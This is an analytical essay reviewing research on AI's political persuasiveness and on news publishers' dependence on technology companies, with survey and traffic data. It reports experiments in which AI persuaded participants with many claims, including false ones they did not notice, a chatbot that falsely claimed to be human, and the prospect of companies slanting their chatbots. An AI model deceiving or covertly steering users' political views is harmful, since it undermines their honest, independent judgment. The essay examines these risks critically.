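Simon and Altay argue that new information rarely changes attitudes for long. Follow-up results mostly support this, though some effects persist. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study with the debaters, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

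In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Of eight strategies, the fact-heavy one was the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign.

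The effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Campaigns put much of their effort into getting existing supporters to act, so AI could matter in an election without changing many minds. But signing a petition takes little effort, and none of these experiments measured actual votes.

### Would anyone listen without being paid?

Simon and Altay respond to such results by noting that researchers pay the participants to talk to the AI. Outside a study, campaigns have to pay to reach people, who can ignore the message or find reasons to dismiss it. Simon and Altay also expect some people to distrust chatbots the way conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia.

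Participants in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so pay doesn't explain all of their attention. But they had already signed up for a survey, which most voters never do.

Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. In a second campaign, they offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. From these trials and the cost of recruiting survey participants, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with video ads.

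The comparison depends on a very generous assumption. Chen's team assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that ads would have only 1% of their survey effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked, and the median guess was 14%. At an ad price of 5 cents per view and a lasting survey effect of 5 points, the two guesses give:

- at 1%: $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per persuaded voter
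- at 14%: $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

With the median guess, ads are about seven to ten times cheaper than chatbots. The 2026 models are more persuasive, but not by enough to close that gap. So the reply holds up well for a campaign that has to get strangers into a conversation. Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg papers, similarly argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that mass persuasion depends on how many people see a message as well as how persuasive it is.

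The reply is much weaker when people open a chatbot by choice, and the company that runs it decides how it answers. Simon and Altay think that slanted answers would cause a backlash and that regulation would make them somewhat harder to produce. They note that no AI company has announced plans to let political parties send users targeted messages through its chatbot. They also concede that a company might slant its own chatbot, and their argument about the cost of reaching voters doesn't apply to that case. For a backlash to happen, users would have to notice the slant, and participants in the debater study were very bad at noticing even false claims.

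Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make people much harder to persuade either. In Chen's 2025 study, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. AI also persuaded some people who disagreed at the start. In the debater study, 48% of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. People who would never start such a conversation may still be protected by avoiding it, but we can't learn much about them from paid experiments.

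Campaigns are also looking for cheaper ways to reach voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with them. A randomised trial of how such texts affect turnout would test Simon and Altay's reply far better than another survey.

### Would a chatbot friend change your vote?

Simon and Altay doubt that a chatbot someone talks to every day would have more influence than one they meet once in a survey. They argue that intense attachments to chatbots are still unusual, and that people who form them remain aware that the other side is artificial. Their main argument is an analogy with romantic partners. Couples tend to share political views, but mostly because people choose partners who already agree with them. There is only modest evidence that partners grow more alike, and little sign that they do so by arguing. Simon and Altay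 therefore see little reason to expect a chatbot to change someone's politics when even a relationship that close rarely does.

The analogy is weaker than it sounds. Partners who agree from the start have little to persuade each other about, so the lack of change is weak evidence of how persuasive they could be. Most spouses also don't try to change each other's vote, whereas someone could instruct a chatbot to try. And in the experiments, AI won by producing many claims very quickly, which doesn't require a close relationship.

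Simon and Altay also suggest, more plausibly, that a chatbot companion may adapt to its user's views. It would then reinforce opinions rather than change them, which they admit could also be a problem.

Repetition is harder to dismiss because, although the effect of one conversation mostly fades, an AI companion can return to a subject every day. Simon and Altay answer that repeated claims lose their force when people distrust the source. That applies to political ads, but people presumably trust a companion they have chosen to confide in. Chen's team expected in 2025 that such bonds would make chatbots more persuasive, though they had no data on it. The later experiments don't provide that data, since they mostly measured the effect of single conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and Wagner's team leave repeated conversations to future work, and warn that AI's advantage over human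 strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

### Experiments on doubt

AI could also affect politics by making people doubt things that are true. Simon and Altay cite Schiff and colleagues (2023) as evidence that the liar's dividend can work for politicians. To test whether AI adds much to it, researchers would have to show convincing AI fakes to only some participants shortly before all of them heard a politician's denial. If the denial worked equally well in both groups, Simon and Altay's doubts that AI adds much would be justified.

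Weikmann and colleagues (2024) ran the German experiment in which deepfakes lowered the credibility of all types of media. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real from fake, whether they had watched a genuine video or a manipulated one, so the loss of confidence can't come only from seeing a fake. Perhaps thinking about the problem was enough, which would fit the worry that constant warnings about AI are themselves harmful. But each person saw a single short clip, and the researchers did not follow up with them, so the drop may have lasted no longer than the effect of a typical political ad.

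Even a small loss of trust could matter, because people already lean towards disbelief. Simon and Altay cite an analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025) of experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at recognising false news, and they doubted true news more often than they believed false news.

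## How AI changes news organisations' dependence on technology companies

The argument of the 2023 essay relies partly on established news outlets keeping most people away from misinformation. In his other line of research, Simon studies what those outlets use AI for and how much power this gives the companies that supply it.

His longest account is *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), a report in *Columbia Journalism Review* that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism funded. Between July 2021 and September 2023, Simon interviewed 134 people at 35 news organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, including the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*, along with 36 outside experts. *Escape Me If You Can* (2024), an article in *Digital Journalism*, draws on 121 interviews at 33 publishers in the same countries and 31 interviews with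 experts. He did both studies as a doctoral student, and the interviews probably overlap a lot, so the article doesn't independently confirm the report.

Simon's long interviews can show why a publisher bought a tool and what its staff worry about, but not how common any of this is, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He began with people whose jobs involved AI and found others through them, so he may have heard more from enthusiasts than from colleagues who never use it. No local outlet took part, and only eight of the organisations he lists are American. Most of the interviews took place before 2023, so they contain little about chatbots, although he did more that year to catch up. Simon also points out that people are unreliable judges of how much time a tool saves them.

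### Retool, rationalise, reshape

Simon uses three verbs to describe what AI does to journalism. One is *retool*, meaning that publishers get new tools for their existing jobs of gathering information, turning it into news, finding an audience and making money. Almost everyone he interviewed mentioned transcription. A German editor used to need three or four hours to type up an hour-long interview and now needs about 15 minutes, though typing out an interview also helps a journalist get to know the material.

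AI *rationalises* news work when calculation replaces intuition, as in a dynamic paywall. A newspaper that gives everyone three free articles could sell more subscriptions by lowering the limit, but it would lose visitors and advertising income. A dynamic paywall uses data such as each visitor's device and what they have read to predict how likely they are to subscribe, and times the request for payment accordingly. Simon's interviewees put the gain in new subscribers at 2% to 10%. But they were comparing the system with a random policy, which is easy to beat, and he found the numbers hard to verify.

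Simon uses *reshapes* to mean that AI changes news organisations and, through them, what the public gets to know. A British investigative reporter told him about fuzzy matching, a technique that finds similar but not identical entries in a dataset, such as two spellings of one name. The reporter uses it on large sets of documents about corruption and tax evasion. It saves time and helps uncover some stories that nobody could have found by hand.

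The gains from AI are uneven, and one British journalist said that checking an AI summary sometimes takes longer than writing one. Where AI does save time, managers decide how to use it. An editor whose outlet had automated much of its reporting on company accounts reassured journalists who feared for their jobs: "We've got more journalism for you to do." Simon compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Newsrooms may therefore use better tools to publish more articles rather than to improve their quality.

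### How a publisher gets locked in

Nearly all these AI tools depend on technology owned by outside companies. A manager at a large British news organisation told Simon, "You can't use AI without using these companies in some way."

Publishers buy AI tools from technology companies because building their own is expensive. Training a large model takes computing power and data that they don't have, and engineers who can earn far more at Google or Apple. Richer publishers do some of the work themselves, but usually on rented computers. The *Financial Times*, for example, has its own system for labelling articles, which runs on infrastructure from Amazon and Google. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper, moved its website to Microsoft's cloud and uses Microsoft's machine learning to personalise it. Its editors also use a Google service to help predict which articles will work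 best behind the paywall.

Once a publisher has built its routines around a supplier, leaving gets expensive too. "It's not like moving a box from A to B," a German IT manager said. In an invented example, if moving to a rival costs £500,000 and saves £100,000 a year, staying is cheaper for a publisher that expects to replace the system within four years anyway. The supplier can therefore charge £100,000 a year more than its rival without losing the customer, a surplus that economists call rent.

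The publisher also loses some control over its own work. The supplier sets the terms of use, decides how far a customer can adapt the tool, and can withdraw it. The Associated Press and the *Los Angeles Times* used Graphiq for interactive graphics until Amazon bought the company in 2017 and ended the service for newsrooms. Other losses are harder to notice. A German data journalist who sends pictures to Google for analysis doesn't know what Google trained the system on or how it might be biased, and the result can influence which story gets written. At the time of Simon's report, some of Amazon's AI services, including its transcription tool, used customers' data to improve Amazon's products unless the customer opted out.

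Publishers still have some choice. Most of those Simon studied use more than one of the big suppliers, and a British data manager thought they were in a good position because AI had become cheap and widely available. Simon is less hopeful about open models, which anyone can download, because running them still takes a lot of computing power, often from the same companies. This seems a little too pessimistic, because a publisher can move an open model to another cloud company. It would still have to rent computers, but switching would cost less.

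Some executives see no problem in depending on technology companies for AI, because they think of it as a utility that a newspaper buys, like electricity, rather than produces itself. But unlike an electricity company, Google competes with newspapers for readers.

In *Escape Me If You Can*, Simon concluded that AI both reshapes and worsens publishers' dependence on technology companies. He had argued in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2022) that platform companies' power over publishers came mainly from controlling distribution, and that AI could extend that power to the means of producing news. The interviews support the claim that AI reshapes dependence better than the claim that it worsens it. They clearly show that platform technology has spread into news production. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the Tow Center report documents services that closed but presents price rises only as a risk.

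### What newsroom policies leave out

Many news organisations have since written rules for using AI. In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2025) compared the policies of 52 organisations around the world. They found that the policies had begun to converge on transparency and human supervision, but largely overlooked publishers' dependence on technology companies.

Human supervision solves only part of the problem, because an editor can check a sentence that an AI tool has written but not a document that the tool failed to find. CNTI's research review *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* similarly concludes that these policies are poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in tools from outside suppliers.

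Disclosing the use of AI can reduce readers' trust. In a survey experiment in the United States, Benjamin Toff and Simon showed people news articles that AI had actually generated, and varied whether they were labelled as such. On average, people trusted the labelled news less, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Trust fell mostly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism, presumably the readers a publisher most wants to keep. Listing an article's sources largely cancelled the effect. A publisher that wants to be open about AI therefore probably does better to show where the information came from than to add a label alone.

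### Readers use AI but don't want it in their newspaper

Simon also surveys the public. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) repeated a survey that Nielsen and Fletcher had run a year earlier in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. For the 2026 report, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people per country in August and September 2026. The table shows the trend in the original six countries.

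| Use of generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week, for anything | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Every day | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| In the past week, to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| In the past week, to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Because the samples are not random, the researchers treat differences of up to two percentage points as meaningless. General use of AI has grown by far more than that, but its use for news has risen by only slightly more than two points each year.

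Many people also encounter AI without choosing to, which Simon and his colleagues call incidental exposure. Across the nine countries, 57% had seen AI answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week, and 49% had come across an AI feature on a news site or app.

The public remains wary of AI in journalism. Only 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, compared with 67% for news made by people. The researchers call this difference the comfort gap, and it has barely changed since 2024.

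These answers seem inconsistent with what people do. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 72% of those who use AI for news trust the answers, which is high given the mistakes testers have found in chatbots' answers about elections. But when asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and only 21% chose more reliable information. The contradiction is partly due to comparing different groups, since few people use AI for news and those who distrust it mostly avoid it. People may also hold a newspaper to a higher standard than a chatbot because they expect a newspaper to have done the reporting.

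That would leave publishers with an unfair share of the blame. Nielsen reports in *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI* that the public is on balance pessimistic about how news media's use of AI will affect society, but optimistic about AI companies' use of it. He suggests that journalists are partly responsible because they publicise their failures, while technology companies talk mostly about the benefits. The *Chicago Sun-Times*, for instance, had to apologise for an AI-made reading list that included imaginary books. His explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

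Much of this research concerns Google, which has long sponsored work at the Reuters Institute, including its annual *Digital News Report*. The 2025 survey belongs to a different part of the institute's work, a programme on AI and news that has outside funding. In the Tow Center report, Simon described Google as the largest international funder of journalism schemes among the platform companies. A funder can influence which questions researchers ask even if it has no influence on their findings. However, the institute's figures on publishers' traffic do not reflect well on Google.

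### A second dependence, for readers

A publisher that rents its AI from Google may also depend on Google for readers. One German manager told Simon that about two thirds of the organisation's online audience came from search, and 90% of that from Google, so Google supplied about 60% of the audience. The manager feared what would happen if Google began answering questions itself and people no longer needed to click.

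Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*. A publisher like the German one would lose a fifth of its online audience from a fall of that size. News executives expect a further drop of 43% over three years, which would leave about 38% of the original traffic, but this is a forecast by people who are worried. AI answers may not explain all of the fall so far. Google changes how it ranks pages, for example, and Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use search engines less. They say they have cut back on search even more than on news, so Google could lose some of its power over publishers to the companies that run chatbots.

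Chatbots are still a small source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital News Report*, puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% of people call AI their main source. The weekly figures differ slightly from the 6% and 9% in Simon's surveys because the *Digital News Report* covers more than 40 markets and was published in June 2026, before YouGov began the fieldwork for Simon's latest survey. Much of the growth was in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In Britain and the United States, chatbot use for news had not risen, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

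In the same chapter's figures, nearly half of the people who get news from chatbots say they regularly follow links to the original source. Across 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click through to news sources from AI, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who never use AI for news. Only 9% of people in those markets did use it, and 4 out of 9 is about 44%.

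Traffic data make that hard to believe. Nielsen gives figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to news sites, for 2,576 sites in late 2025:

| Source | Visits sent to the 2,576 sites | Average per site |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 6 billion | 2.3 million |
| Facebook | About 1 billion | 390,000 |
| ChatGPT | 4.6 million | 1,800 |
| Perplexity (an AI search engine) | 449,422 | 170 |

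Google sent about 1,300 times as many visits as ChatGPT. In the survey, only about five times as many people said they often click through from search as from AI. The two sources don't measure quite the same thing, since people use Google far more often and for many other purposes, and ChatGPT is only one chatbot. But the gap is so wide that people probably click much less than they say. The Reuters Institute warns that answers to such questions may overestimate or underestimate what people do.

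Google's AI summaries may also hurt outlets that explain the news more than those that break it. In Britain, Google shows the summaries for questions about the background to the news, but not for searches about the latest news.

### Payment instead of readers

AI companies that don't send readers to publishers could pay them for their journalism instead. Nielsen cites a figure from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare of only about 50 deals so far between publishers and AI companies. The World Association of News Publishers alone includes more than 3,000 publishing companies, so fewer than 2% of large and medium-sized publishers have a deal. Simon had predicted in the Tow Center report that groups such as News Corp and Axel Springer would be able to negotiate, but that the *Oxford Mail* might not. Dependence is therefore worst for the small and local outlets that his interviews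 left out.

Publishers can refuse to let AI companies use their work. Nielsen cites a count in which 79% of top news sites block the programs that collect text for training AI models, and 71% also block those that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Blocking protects publishers' work, but chatbots can still answer using other material, which companies and campaigns are eager to provide. In the United States, public relations staff outnumber reporters by more than six to one, and they increasingly write so that AI systems will pick up their texts. The danger that chatbots will rely on such material is more ordinary than that of deepfakes, and it doesn't require anyone to publish false information.

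Nielsen sees several ways AI companies might pay publishers. Technology companies such as Microsoft and Cloudflare are building marketplaces where thousands of publishers could sell access, probably at very low prices. AI companies might instead pay a lot to a few news agencies, which already sell news in bulk. Reuters publishes more than two million text stories a year and gets roughly half its revenue from one customer, the London Stock Exchange Group. A similar deal with an AI company would pay for reporting, but it would make the agency dependent on that company for income and do little for other news organisations. Nielsen thinks many publishers would probably be paid well only if governments forced AI companies to pay, which would be slow and could bring other countries into conflict with the United States.
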